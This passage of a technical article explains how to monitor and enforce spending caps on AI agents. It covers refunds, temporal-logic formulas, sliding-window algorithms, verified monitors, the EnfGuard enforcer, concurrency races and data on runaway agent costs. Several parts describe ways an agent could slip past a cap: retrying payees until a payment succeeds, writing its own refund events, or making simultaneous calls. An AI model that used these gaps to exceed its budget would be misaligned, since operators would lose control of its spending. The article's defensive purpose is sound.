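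Card companies make a similar choice. Marqeta, which processes card payments for other businesses, doesn't count declined authorizations toward its limits on the amount or number of transactions. But Marqeta's *Velocity Controls* also describes a setting that applies a limit only to declined transactions. A separate limit on refusals could catch an agent that keeps trying different amounts or payees until a payment goes through.

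### Refunds in a net total

V1's refund lowers A's total from $300 to $210, so A has broken a gross cap of $250 but not a net cap of the same amount. Whoever writes a net cap also has to decide when a refund counts.

A refund can count from when it arrives or belong to the payment it returns. Suppose V1 had sent the $90 back on Tuesday at 19:00, 25 hours after the payment settled. By then, only the two payments to V2, worth $120, are still in the total. If the refund counts from its arrival, the total falls to $30 and A can spend another $220. If it belongs to the original payment, it has no effect because that payment has already left the window, so the total stays at $120 and A can spend another $130.

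If refunds count when they arrive, an agent can spend well above its cap. If A has spent nothing today and receives a $200 refund for a purchase from last month, its total is −$200. It can then spend $450 before the total reaches the $250 cap. Attaching each refund to its original payment avoids this, since last month's payment is outside the window.

Marqeta instead lets a refund restore the amount available to spend, but never above the limit. In its example, a cardholder with a $100 daily limit who receives a $75 refund for a purchase from the previous day can still spend only $100, not $175.

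The program has to set a negative total to zero when the refund arrives, not just when it checks the limit. Otherwise, after a $200 refund and $450 of new payments, the total is $250, which isn't negative, so the rule would change nothing. For a calendar day, an equivalent rule is that the agent breaks the limit if, counting from some earlier payment that day, its payments minus its refunds exceed $250. This has the same form as the token-bucket formula, which also checks every possible starting point.

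None of these rules stops an agent from repeatedly paying and getting refunds. If A pays V1 $100, gets it back and does this 50 times in a day, its net total never exceeds $100, although $5,000 has left the account. Each round can cost a fee, and the payee holds the money until the refund arrives.

A gross cap doesn't subtract refunds, so it ends the cycle of buying, returning and buying again. In an example from Lithic's *Spend Limits*, a cardholder with a limit of $1,000 a month buys something for $900 and returns it. Lithic then declines a second purchase of $900, because refunds don't reduce monthly totals. Before May 2024, settled refunds restored the available amount for limits of every length.

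Lithic kept the old rule for lifetime limits, since cardholders expect to spend refunded money again. It makes sense to treat lifetime limits differently from daily or monthly ones. A gross total over a day or month falls as old payments leave the window, so ignoring a refund reduces what the agent can spend only temporarily. In a lifetime budget, the agent would lose the refunded amount permanently. An operator can combine a gross daily cap of $250 with a net lifetime cap of $10,000. Pay-and-refund cycles can still push gross spending past the lifetime cap, but by no more than $250 a day.

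A limit on the number of payments also helps. At Marqeta and Equals Money, another card provider, a refund restores the amount available, but the original purchase still counts towards the number of transactions. A cardholder with $100 available and a limit of three transactions a day can therefore make at most $300 of purchases that day, even if each one is refunded.

Reversals need a separate rule because the money never left the account. Cross River, a US bank that supports card programs, lowers its counters when a merchant reverses an authorization, according to its *Velocity controls*. Highnote, a card company, has conflicting documentation. Its guide to spend rules says that reversals lower the cumulative total and refunds do not, while its *Configure velocity controls* says that neither does. An operator who depends on how Highnote counts reversals should test it with a small payment.

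Whichever rule applies, a refund should count only after the money has arrived. Lithic ignores unsettled refunds in its limits for every time period. The agent must not be able to write refund events, because it could then increase its own budget. If an agent issues refunds to customers, those refunds are its spending, and its cap should apply to their total without subtracting sales.

### The agents missing from a net total

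The obvious way to write a net cap is to compute two totals and subtract one from the other:

`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,1440) settle(i,u,v,a)) AND (r <- SUM c; u ONCE[0,1440) refund(i,j,u,v,c)) AND s - r > 250`

This formula reports only agents that have received a refund. An empty group produces no row, so an agent without a refund has no row in the second total, and AND has nothing to combine with its payments. That agent could spend $10,000 without being reported.

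The mistake is easy to make. Basin and colleagues use the same pattern in a bank-account rule that forbids further withdrawals by users whose withdrawals have exceeded their deposits throughout the past week. By the paper's definition, a user who has never deposited anything has no deposit total, so the rule doesn't apply to them, even though any withdrawal they make overdraws the account.

The repair is to put payments and refunds into one sum, with refunds as negative amounts:

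`(s <- SUM a; u ((ONCE[0,1440) settle(i,u,v,a)) OR (EXISTS j, c. ((ONCE[0,1440) refund(i,j,u,v,c)) AND a = 0 - c)))) AND s > 250`

Every agent with a payment or a refund now has a total. Each refund has its own number i, so two equal refunds from one payee stay separate. A refund can't merge with a payment because one amount is negative and the other positive.

For agent A, this formula gives 180 − 90 = $90, because it leaves out the pending payments. Adding a third alternative for open reservations, `((NOT end(i)) SINCE allow(i,u,v,a))`, gives the $210 in the table above.

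This version counts refunds from their arrival. To attach them to the original payments, the part after OR becomes:

`EXISTS j, b, c. ((ONCE[0,1440) settle(j,u,v,b)) AND (ONCE refund(i,j,u,v,c)) AND a = 0 - c)`

A refund then lowers the total only while payment j is still in the window. This is the better choice for a net cap, because refunds of payments outside the window cannot add to the day's budget.

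### Amounts that change after approval

The amount that settles can differ from the amount the gateway approved. In an example from Stripe, a merchant collects $92 on a $75 authorization. Restaurants add tips to the original authorization, and hotels add room service. At US fuel pumps, the first request is for $1, and the default hold is $100 because nobody knows the price until the tank is full. A per-call limit applied only to the first request would count the payment as $1.

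The log can record such changes without a new kind of event. To raise a hotel reservation from $100 to $120, the gateway writes end(i) and allow(i,u,v,120) in the same entry. This ends the old reservation but not the new one, because under SINCE an end(i) doesn't affect a reservation that begins in the same entry. The same two events can lower a reservation after a partial reversal. If a merchant collects a payment in parts, each part needs its own payment number, since two equal parts would otherwise merge.

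When the payment settles, the reservation formula replaces the reserved amount with the final one. This keeps the record correct but may show that the agent is already over its cap. If every payment settled about 23% above its authorization, as in the $75 example, $250 in authorized payments would settle for $307. An operator who needs $250 as a firm maximum would also have to reserve the expected extra amount.

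Some card limits don't include these later changes. Cross River applies its limits to authorizations and reversals but not to the messages that complete a payment. Other charges go through without the provider's approval. Lithic's limits cannot block a charge that a merchant submits without requesting authorization. The card network may also approve a payment that Stripe declined. Stripe then holds no money for it, but the merchant can still collect. The reservation formula includes both kinds of charge once they settle, if the gateway imports them from the provider's records.

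The price of a call to a language model depends on the length of the answer, so the gateway has to reserve an estimate or a maximum. Even a maximum may be too low. Khan points out that providers charge for some models' hidden reasoning, which the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover. If a user cancels an answer partway through, the final usage record may never arrive. The cost is then unknown, and the cautious choice is to keep the full reservation until the provider's bill shows the real figure.

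It is best to record each fee as a payment with its own number. Then, if A pays $90 plus a $2 fee and V1 refunds only the $90, the $2 stays in the net total.

SUM ignores currency, so it would add 90 euros and 90 dollars to get 180, which isn't the total in either currency. Stripe and Cross River avoid this by keeping limits in the currency of the card or account and converting other amounts. At Stripe the converted amount isn't final until the merchant captures the payment, so the gateway should update it at settlement like any other changed amount. The log and the limit also need to use the same unit. Stripe's limits are in the smallest unit of the currency, so a cap of $250 is written as 25000. If the log were in whole dollars, comparing it with that number would let A spend $25,000.

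## Computing the totals quickly and correctly

The definition of a sum in MFOTL specifies the total at each time point but not how to compute it. The simplest program adds up the whole window again after every event, which is slow when the window is large. Maslen and Rockmore (2025), in *How to Compute a Moving Sum*, count the operations for a window of n values in a log of N. Adding up the whole window each time takes (n − 1)(N − n/2) additions, while keeping a running total takes 2N − n − 1 additions and subtractions. An agent that makes 20 payments an hour has 480 of them in a 24-hour window. For a log of 10,000 payments, about three weeks' worth, the first method takes 4,675,040 operations and the running total takes 19,519.

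### Adding what enters and subtracting what leaves

To keep a running total, the program needs a table with one row per group and a queue of the payments in the window, oldest first. When a new event arrives, the program first removes every payment that is now too old from the front of the queue and subtracts its amount from the total of its group. It then puts the new payment at the back of the queue, adds its amount and compares the total with the cap. Suppose agent A makes a fifth payment, of $30, at 10:05 on Tuesday:

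| New York time | Leaves | Enters | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | | $90 | $90 |
| Monday 14:00 | | $90 | $180 |
| Monday 23:30 | | $60 | $240 |
| Tuesday 00:15 | | $60 | $300 |
| Tuesday 10:05 | $90 | $30 | $240 |

In their 2015 paper, Basin and colleagues describe this method for aggregations that apply directly to a ONCE formula. Each row stores the number of matches for CNT, the sum for SUM, and both for AVG. The program can find the right row quickly using a hash table or a balanced search tree.

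The matches form a set, so the total should count duplicates only once. If the logger writes A's first payment at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with the same call number, the payment should stay in the total until 10:10 on Tuesday. The program therefore stores how many copies of each match are in the window. It adds the amount when the first copy enters and subtracts it when the last copy leaves.

An empty group should have no row, so the program can store a count next to each sum and delete the row when the count reaches zero. The sum alone isn't reliable, because a payment of $90 and a refund recorded as −$90 also add up to zero.

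### Why a maximum needs a queue of candidates

Subtraction works for sums and counts because it exactly undoes addition, but no operation undoes taking a maximum. If the largest payment in the window was $90 and that payment leaves, the next largest can't be computed from that amount alone.

The usual remedy is a queue of candidates, which *Sliding window order statistics in sublinear space* (2018) calls the canonical structure for sliding-window minimums. For a maximum, the queue holds only payments that could still be the largest. Once a $90 payment arrives, an earlier $70 payment can no longer be the maximum, because it is smaller and will leave the window first. The program deletes such payments from the back of the queue before adding the new one, so the amounts decrease from front to back and the first is the maximum.

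Here is the queue for five payments by one agent, with a 24-hour window:

| Time | Payment | Deleted as too old | Deleted as too small | Queue | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | $70 | | | 70 | $70 |
| Monday 12:00 | $90 | | 70 | 90 | $90 |
| Monday 18:00 | $40 | | | 90, 40 | $90 |
| Tuesday 08:00 | $60 | | 40 | 90, 60 | $90 |
| Tuesday 13:00 | $50 | 90 | | 60, 50 | $60 |

At the last payment, the $90 is 25 hours old. The program removes it and finds the new maximum, $60, already at the front.

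Each payment enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per payment is small and does not grow with the window. *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element* uses two such queues to find the maximum and the minimum together, within the comparison limit stated in its title. A single payment can still require much more work than average. For example, after 480 payments of steadily decreasing size, one large payment removes all 480 from the queue.

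*In-Order Sliding-Window Aggregation in Worst-Case Constant Time* (Tangwongsan, Hirzel and Schneider, 2020) presents DABA, an algorithm for systems where every decision has to be fast. Each operation takes at most a fixed number of aggregation steps, whatever the size of the window. DABA works for any associative operator, including those with no inverse. For a payment agent, the simple queue is enough because 480 deletions take so little time.

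### Whole cents instead of fractions

Subtraction undoes addition only if the arithmetic is exact. Most programs store decimal amounts as floating-point numbers, which introduces rounding errors. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so payments of $0.10 and $0.20 would break a cap of $0.30.

A running total makes this worse because the rounding errors stay in it. In an example by Maslen and Rockmore, one very large value passes through a window of three. After it has left, the correct sum is about 0.3, but the running total is 0.1, and the error remains in every later sum. An undefined value, which floating-point arithmetic calls NaN ("not a number"), is worse. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, and subtracting the NaN again doesn't remove it. Comparisons such as > and ≤ are always false when either side is NaN. A monitor that checks for s > 250 would therefore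 never report the agent again, while a gateway that requires s + a ≤ 250 would refuse all the agent's later payments.

Integers avoid both problems. If the log and the cap are both in whole cents, addition and subtraction are exact. Services that charge fractions of a cent need a smaller unit, such as millionths of a dollar. A 64-bit integer can still hold more than nine trillion dollars in that unit. Averages are rarely whole numbers, but a rule can often avoid the division. For example, "the largest payment m is more than twice the average" can be written as `m * c > 2 * s`, where c is the count and s is the sum.

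### Time buckets

To compute an exact sliding total, the program must store every payment in the window. For an agent that makes thousands of payments a minute, it may be better to store one sum per time bucket, such as an hour. A 24-hour window then overlaps at most 25 buckets, however many payments there are. Buckets also work for counts and maxima.

Hourly buckets make the total less accurate at the old end of the window, where one bucket usually lies only partly inside. If the program counts that bucket in full, the total covers up to 25 hours. The cap is then slightly too strict, and A's first payment, made at 10:00 on Monday, counts until 11:00 on Tuesday. If the program leaves the bucket out, the total may cover only 23 hours. An agent could then spend $250 at 10:55 on Monday and another $250 at 10:05 on Tuesday, less than 24 hours later. A safety limit should therefore count the whole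 bucket. Five-minute buckets reduce the error to five minutes and need at most 289 sums per agent.

Buckets also discard the call numbers, so a program that uses buckets has to detect duplicates before it adds an amount.

### The 2015 measurements

Basin and colleagues timed their extension of MonPoly on the six fraud policies described earlier. They generated logs of 400 to 2,000 days in which 500 users made an average of five withdrawals a day, and used only 100 users for the policy on peaks. They compared MonPoly with STREAM, a research system for querying streams of data, and with PostgreSQL. These are the times in seconds for 2,000 days, on a desktop computer:

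| Policy | STREAM | MonPoly | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum over 31 days | 14 | 48 | 1,650 |
| sum, while a flag is on | 28 | 50 | over 3,600 |
| sum, with limits set by users | failed | 101 | over 3,600 |
| maximum against average | failed | 110 | 3,458 |
| average number of withdrawals | 19 | 48 | 1,650 |
| number of peaks (100 users) | 59 | 395 | 2,099 |

For the 31-day sum, MonPoly's running time grew in proportion to the log's length, from 9 seconds for 400 days to 48 seconds for 2,000. The 2,000-day log, the longest, contains about five million withdrawals, so MonPoly processed roughly 100,000 a second. PostgreSQL's time grew about 22-fold, from 76 seconds to 1,650, for a log five times as long. MonPoly used less than 50 MB of memory for every policy and log length, while PostgreSQL used between about 400 MB and 4 GB on the longest logs it finished.

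PostgreSQL did badly because the queries treat time as ordinary data, so the database cannot use the order of the log. An engineer who instead keeps a running total in a database table and updates it with each payment would not have this problem. STREAM was faster than MonPoly wherever it worked, but it ran out of memory on the limits set by users and stopped with an error on the policy that uses MAX.

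The count of peaks was much slower to check than the other policies. MonPoly processed about 2,500 withdrawals a second, a fortieth of its rate for the simple sum. The slow step is matching every withdrawal in the window with its user's average. If 100 users each make five withdrawals a day, a 31-day window holds about 15,500 withdrawals, and the program repeats the matching at each time point. It cannot just add the withdrawals that enter the window and subtract those that leave, because each new withdrawal changes the user's average and can change which old withdrawals count as peaks. Putting one aggregation inside another does not explain the slowdown, since the average number of withdrawals per user also does this and took no longer than the simple sum.

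The alternative formula for peaks, which compares each payment with the average at the time, should need less computation. Whether a payment counts as a peak never changes after the payment is made, so a running count is enough. Basin and colleagues did not time that version.

### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

Running totals, candidate queues and copy counts make a monitor faster, but they give its programmers more chances to make mistakes. One answer is to prove the program correct, as Schneider, Basin and colleagues did in 2019 for a monitor called VeriMon in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a human-written proof). Isabelle can also turn the verified algorithm into executable code. On one formula, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second and MonPoly processed 23,000.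 VeriMon did not yet support aggregation.

Its successor, VeriMon+, supports counts, sums, averages, minima, maxima and medians. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues also gave it a new sliding-window algorithm that handles SINCE as well as ONCE. For each match in the window, the program stores the latest time it occurred and removes the match only when that time is too old, so a match that occurs again stays in the window for as long as it should.

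A second list records which matches have survived since they first occurred. With the earlier formula for reservations open for at least seven days, the program stores a match when the gateway allows a payment but does not report it yet. If the payment ends on the third day, the program deletes the match from the second list but keeps the stored entry. When that entry reaches the window on the seventh day, the program no longer finds the match in the second list and reports nothing. Deleting from one list is faster than searching all the stored entries whenever a payment ends.

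As the paper defines the aggregation step, VeriMon+ takes the full table of matches at each time point, splits it into groups and computes every total afresh instead of keeping running totals. This probably explains why it was slower than MonPoly in a test that involved finding the most frequent value in a log of 60 time units. With 100 events per time unit, VeriMon+ took 29.9 seconds and MonPoly took 0.3. With 200, VeriMon+ exceeded the 60-second limit, while MonPoly took 0.9 seconds. VeriMon+ was often faster on formulas that combine several kinds of event without aggregation. On one of these, with 1,000 events per time unit, it took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38.

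Even the slow result is about 200 events a second, far more than an agent limited to 20 calls an hour produces. VeriMon+ could therefore check a single agent's cap directly. For a large fleet with long windows, an operator could run a faster monitor and use the verified one to check its answers on samples. Basin, Krstić and colleagues recommend both uses in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*.

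### Errors in unverified monitors

To find errors, Schneider and colleagues generated random formulas and logs and compared VeriMon's output on them with another monitor's. They found two errors in MonPoly. It could report a violation at a time point after the end of the log, and an error in heavily optimized code gave wrong results for certain formulas that list the same variables in different orders. They also found three discrepancies involving equality in DejaVu, a monitor for formulas about the past.

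The comparison with VeriMon+ turned up errors in aggregation. MonPoly has a special algorithm for a maximum or minimum over a window that excludes the present, and it handled values incorrectly when they left the window. A rule that compares a new payment with the largest earlier one uses such a window:

`m <- MAX a; u ONCE[1,1440) pay(i,u,v,a)`

MonPoly also crashed when computing the median of an even number of text values. It accepted empty time intervals, such as [0,0), and reported false matches for them. Someone might write [0,0) to mean "now", but the correct form is [0,0]. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues proposed corrections, which are now in MonPoly's development version.

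This kind of test also works for other logics. *Verified Online Monitoring for MTL with Lattice-based Semantics* presents a separately developed verified monitor, which exposed bugs in the tool Reelay.

### What the proof covers

The theorem about VeriMon+ establishes that every match the program reports is a true match of the formula, and that the program eventually reports every match that no later event could change. Only future operators cause a delay, and limits on totals don't need them. For a formula about the past, the program reaches its verdict on an entry as soon as it has processed that entry.

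The proof does not cover all the code that runs. VeriMon+ uses MonPoly's unverified programs for reading formulas and logs, and about 170 lines of unverified code connect them to the verified part. A fault in this unverified code could change a correct formula before it reaches the verified algorithm. The theorem also sets no limit on running time or memory.

A proof can also rest on a wrong definition. Nicolas Kaletsch reported a mistake in how VeriMon+ calculates medians, and Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues corrected it in October 2021 in *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (2020). The definition of the logic and the program both use the same function to calculate medians. If that function is wrong, both give the same wrong answer and the proof still succeeds. They also share the function for sums, so it is worth checking that function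 by hand on a few small examples.

Whoever writes a rule is still responsible for getting the formula and the log right. If the formula leaves out the call number, equal payments merge into one and VeriMon+ reports no breach by A, which the theorem counts as correct for that formula. The theorem also assumes that timestamps never decrease and that the log is a true record. It does not rule out a missing payment, a window in the wrong time zone or a grouping variable that gives an agent a new cap in every session.

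## Blocking the call that would break the cap

Even a correct monitor reports a breach only after it has happened. When MonPoly reports agent A at 00:15 on Tuesday, the fourth payment is already on its way to V2. To keep A within $250, the gateway must hold each payment until an enforcer has checked it, and drop any that would break the cap.

### Verdicts and commands

An enforcer responds to each new event with a command, where a monitor would only give a verdict. In a 2025 talk on EnfGuard, Hublet and colleagues distinguish reactive commands, which respond to an event, from proactive ones, which the enforcer can issue at any clock tick. A cap mainly needs reactive commands, because the enforcer has to act when an agent requests a payment.

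An enforcer is limited by how much control it has over events. Hublet, Basin and Krstić illustrate this with doors in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. The enforcer can keep a door shut, so "open" is suppressible. It can also shut a door, so "close" is causable. It can only observe a knock, because the person outside decides whether to knock. No enforcer can therefore guarantee that nobody ever knocks, although a monitor could easily check that rule.

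The events in a payment log divide in the same way:

| Kind | Events | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| suppressible | allow(i,u,v,a) | the gateway, before any money moves |
| causable | refuse(k), alert(u) | the gateway, at any time |
| only observable | ask(k,i,u,v,a), settle(i,u,v,a), end(i), refund(i,j,u,v,c) | the agent, the payee or the payment provider |

The enforcer can observe the agent's request but cannot suppress it, because the agent has already made it. Instead, the enforcer suppresses the gateway's approval. A suppressed approval never enters the log, so a refused payment does not count towards later totals.

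An enforcer is sound if the trace it produces always obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves a trace that already obeys the rule unchanged. A gateway that refuses every payment is sound for any spending cap but not transparent, because it also blocks payments the cap allows. Hublet and colleagues prove that EnfGuard's algorithm is sound for every rule in its enforceable language and transparent for part of that language. The proofs don't cover the roughly 11,000 lines of code that implement the algorithm.

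### Where the sum may stand

The earlier formula for a breach, which computes s and adds `AND s > 250`, leaves an enforcer nothing to suppress but payments that A has already made. In their 2022 paper on the doors, Hublet and colleagues describe a form of rule that avoids this problem. The rule must say that some situation never occurs, and every version of that situation must include a suppressible event or lack a causable one. The enforcer can then prevent the situation by suppressing the event or causing the missing one. Hublet and colleagues prove that any enforceable rule about the past and present is equivalent to a rule in this form.

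That paper's language had no aggregations. EnfGuard added them in 2025 but restricted how an enforcer can control them. The enforcer cannot cause an aggregation, meaning it cannot make a sum equal a chosen value. It can suppress an aggregation only by removing every match of the inner formula, and only if there is a grouping variable, because an ungrouped sum over no matches still returns 0.

Suppressing the sum doesn't work for a cap, because the matches include past payments. The sum can still serve as a condition next to a suppressible event. EnfGuard allows an author to name part of a formula, which keeps the rule readable:

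`LET total(u,s) = s <- SUM b; u (((NOT end(j)) SINCE allow(j,u,w,b)) OR (ONCE[0,1440) settle(j,u,w,b)))`

`IN ALWAYS NOT (EXISTS i, u, v, a, s. (allow(i,u,v,a) AND total(u,s) AND s > 250))`

The first line is the total of earlier reservations and settled payments. The second forbids approving a payment while the agent's total is above $250. The sum doesn't need a grouping variable here, so the same pattern works for a single cap on a whole fleet.

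The enforcer adds the proposed approval to the trace before evaluating the rule. SINCE includes the present time point, so s includes the proposed payment. At A's fourth payment, s is 300 and the enforcer suppresses the approval.

This rule can undercount a reservation when its amount changes. To raise a hotel reservation from $100 to $120, the gateway writes end(i) and a new allow event in one entry. If the new total would exceed the cap, the enforcer suppresses the allow event but not end(i), so the original $100 drops out of the total even though the hotel can still collect it. The gateway can avoid this by requesting the extra $20 as a separate payment. A change that the provider has already made needs its own type of event, which the enforcer can observe but not suppress.

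EnfGuard also rejects rules whose commands change the sum that triggered them. For example, under the rule "whenever the fees add up to x, charge a fee of x", if the fees were $2 and $3, the enforcer would add a $5 fee, which raises the sum to $10, then add a $10 fee, and so on without end.

### EnfGuard's speed

Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on 39 policies in six groups, including rules on privacy, a phone-data project at Nokia and a large distributed computing platform. One group is the six fraud policies from Basin and colleagues' 2015 paper. EnfGuard could express all 39. Its predecessor, WhyEnf, could express 17 and gave wrong results on test cases for two of those.

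The speed tests replayed each log at increasing speeds until the slowest decision took longer than the gap between timestamps. On the fraud policies, EnfGuard kept up with 20 to 640 events a second, depending on the policy. MonPoly, which only had to report violations, handled 5,120 events a second, the highest rate tested, on all six. The longest wait for a decision was 27 milliseconds or less for four of the policies and 392 milliseconds for the slowest. With simpler rules, EnfGuard reached about 14,000 events a second. It failed to keep up with the log's original speed on only one of the 39 policies.

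Even at 20 events a second, or 72,000 an hour, one copy of EnfGuard could serve 900 agents if each agent makes 20 payments an hour and each payment produces four events. A wait of 0.4 seconds hardly matters for a payment, though it might matter for an agent that makes many small calls to a metered service.

### Totals that rise with nothing to block

Some increases in a total come from outside the agent. Suppose a $90 refund from V1 has brought A's net total down to $210. If the bank reverses the refund, the total returns to $300 although A has done nothing. A supplier might also charge a $35 late fee when A is at $240, or the operator might lower A's cap to $200. The late captures and forced charges described earlier have the same effect.

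A net total can rise even when no event occurs. In the earlier example, A received a $200 refund for an old purchase and then spent $450, for a net total of $250. The refund leaves the 24-hour window before the payments do, so the total jumps to $450. Attaching refunds to their original payments prevents this jump. A gross cap also prevents it, and avoids the problem of reversed refunds.

Because of such increases, no enforcer can guarantee that A's total never exceeds $250. The rule above is enforceable because it only forbids approving a payment that would leave the total above the cap. Outside charges can still push A over the cap, but A then cannot spend any more until the total falls.

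The enforcer can also respond to the increase itself. This rule makes it send an alert:

`ALWAYS NOT (EXISTS u, s. (total(u,s) AND s > 250 AND NOT alert(u)))`

The missing alert is the part the enforcer can change. As written, the rule causes an alert at every time point while the total is too high, so an operator would probably add a condition that no alert has gone out in the last hour. If the provider lets the gateway cancel pending payments, cancellations can be causable events too.

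To keep outside charges from breaking the cap, the operator has to leave room for them. If late fees never exceed $35 a day, the gateway can stop approving payments at $215, but A can then no longer use the last $35 for ordinary purchases.

### Two calls at once

A correct rule can still fail if the gateway checks two payments at the same time. Suppose A has spent $150 and requests two payments of $90. Each check reads a total of $150, adds $90 and gets $240, which is under the cap. The gateway approves both, and the total reaches $330, which is over the cap.

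In general, let S be the recorded total, and suppose k calls pass the check before the gateway records any of them. Each amount is at most C − S, or it would have failed the check, and at most the per-call limit L. The total can therefore reach

S + k · min(L, C − S)

The excess over the cap is largest, at (k − 1)·L, when exactly L remains, so that S = C − L. For agent A, two simultaneous calls can exceed the cap by $100, and ten can exceed it by $900. A rate limit doesn't necessarily help, because simultaneous calls can also all read the same old count.

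This can happen even on a single processor. Many agent programs use Python's asyncio library, which runs one piece of code at a time but switches to another whenever the first is waiting. If a program checks the budget, waits for the service to reply and then records the cost, all the other calls can run their own checks during the wait.

Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that each called a language model once. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, and the program checked whether an estimate of 31 would fit. Khan ran five versions of the program 30 times each:

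| Version | Budget | Runs over budget | Average spend | Calls allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 |
| Rust, budget divided in three | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget divided in three | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 |
| Rust, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

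The last version spent so little because its prompt was much shorter. The 30 runs of each version are close to one run repeated, since the model's settings made its output almost deterministic. The runs show that the fault occurs whenever the code has this form and the budget is small enough, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real agents. The version without a lock stayed within budgets of 69 or more only because three calls happened to fit.

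### Reserving in one step

The gateway can avoid this by checking the total and reserving the amount in a single step that no other call can interrupt. The first $90 payment then raises A's total to $240 before the second check begins, and the second payment fails because it would bring the total to $330. An ordinary program can do this with a lock, which only one call can hold at a time. The call needs the lock only while it checks and reserves, not while it waits for the provider. The gateway later replaces the reservation with the final amount, under the rules for ending reservations given earlier.

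If the running total is in a database, one statement can do both jobs:

`UPDATE budgets SET used = used + 90 WHERE agent = 'A' AND used + 90 <= 250`

The gateway sends the payment only if the statement changed a row. Statements for the same agent that arrive at the same time have to run one after another, so the second one reads the new total.

An enforcer that handles log entries one at a time also prevents the race, if the gateway waits for its answer and gives each payment its own entry. The enforcer then approves the first $90 payment and refuses the second. If both payments arrive in one entry, the total for each is $330. As Hublet and colleagues describe the algorithm, it finds all the violations in an entry before changing anything, so it would suppress both payments even though one would fit under the cap. This counts as transparent because the original entry did break the rule.

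If two copies of the enforcer run on different servers, the race returns unless they share one total. Khan's library also has this limit because it works only within a single process. Khan sketches an extension in which a central service keeps the total and grants each process a temporary reservation, but has not built a production version. The hard part is deciding what to do if the connection breaks before a process has reported its actual cost.

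### Dividing the budget

Giving each sub-agent its own share of the cap avoids the need to track a shared total. If the shares add up to at most $250, the sub-agents cannot exceed $250 together, however many calls they make at once. *Concordat*'s allowances for child agents work this way.

Khan's library uses the programming language Rust to make it harder to divide a budget incorrectly. A budget is a value that the program can use only once. Splitting it produces smaller budgets and uses up the original, so code that copies a budget or spends it again after splitting does not compile. Khan translated the faulty Python pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them. A correctly locked counter kept to the budget just as well, but in Rust a programmer who forgets the lock does not get a working program.

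Dividing a budget can leave part of it unusable. In the test with 60 units, each sub-agent had 20. The estimate for a call was 31, so none could make one, while the shared counter with a lock allowed one call. If three sub-agents split $250 equally, each has $83.33 and can't pay a $90 bill, although the whole budget would cover two. Equal shares suit many small payments, but a shared total with a lock is better for a few large ones.

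### Overruns in practice and the cost of reserving

Khan's catalog has 110 entries: the 63 confirmed incidents, 28 cases in which developers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases. Of these entries, 27 concern retry loops, and 11 concern work delegated to several sub-agents, where the race can occur. The largest reported loss, by a single user, is about $2,150.

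Khan searched the public issue trackers of English-language open-source projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars for phrases such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The selection therefore favored projects with known cost problems and left out commercial products with private trackers. Two people agreed well on whether an entry was a bug, a feature request or a developer's statement (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on the cause (a kappa of 0.44), so the counts of retry loops and delegation faults are rough. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget keywords and found possible cases in 12, but only one person classified those.

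In another experiment, a single agent kept retrying a failing task with a budget of two cents. Five existing controls let it overspend in all 30 runs. The step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen count steps, not money. A cost callback and LiteLLM's proxy counted money, but only after each call returned, so they let through the call that broke the budget. Khan's library blocked that call in advance, so the agent never overspent. In a similar test, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates did equally well. The benefit for a single agent thus comes from reserving the money before the call, which is possible in any language.

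When the price of a call is unknown, reserving too much can block calls that the budget could pay for. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost of a model call on average, with a median of 2.5 times. If a call costs $10 but reserves $62, only four calls fit into a $250 budget at once, although the budget could pay for 25. The unused part of each reservation becomes available again after the call, but the last part of the budget may be too small for another reservation. In a test with a five-cent budget and 40 tasks, the library allowed 22, refused 18 and left 19% of the budget unspent.

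More accurate estimates reduce this waste. A method that adjusts to past calls lowered the median to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the text with the provider's service brought it close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. An ordinary payment needs no estimate, because the agent states the amount and the gateway reserves exactly that.

A reservation also can't correct for underreported charges. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of what it charged, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the actual bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%. An operator that relies on reported usage should therefore compare it with the bill regularly.

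### Bounds computed before a run

An enforcer decides call by call, but the person who approves an agent's work may want to know the worst case before it starts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, compute one for runs made up of several steps. Step v may take at most m_v attempts. If a step fails, it may send the work back to an earlier step for repair, which gives the repeated steps a fresh set of attempts. With at most R rounds of repair, the number of attempts in the whole run is at most

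(R + 1) · Σ m_v

A run with three steps, five attempts per step and two rounds of repair can take at most 3 · 5 · (1 + 2) = 45 attempts. R, the limit on repair rounds, has to apply to the whole run, because if every step had its own allowance, two steps could send work back to each other forever.

The formula limits the number of attempts, so capping the money spent also requires a limit on the cost of each attempt. If each attempt can make only one payment of at most $100, the worst case for this run is $4,500. The actual cost will usually be far lower, since most steps don't fail five times in every round.

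A cap of $250 would limit the same run much more tightly, but it might stop the work halfway. An agent could pay for a flight and then have too little left for the hotel. If the worst case fits into the remaining budget, the gateway can reserve the whole amount before the run starts, and the cap will never interrupt it. The worst case for the run above is too large to reserve. For smaller runs, the reservation makes money unavailable for other work, just as a high estimate does for a single call.

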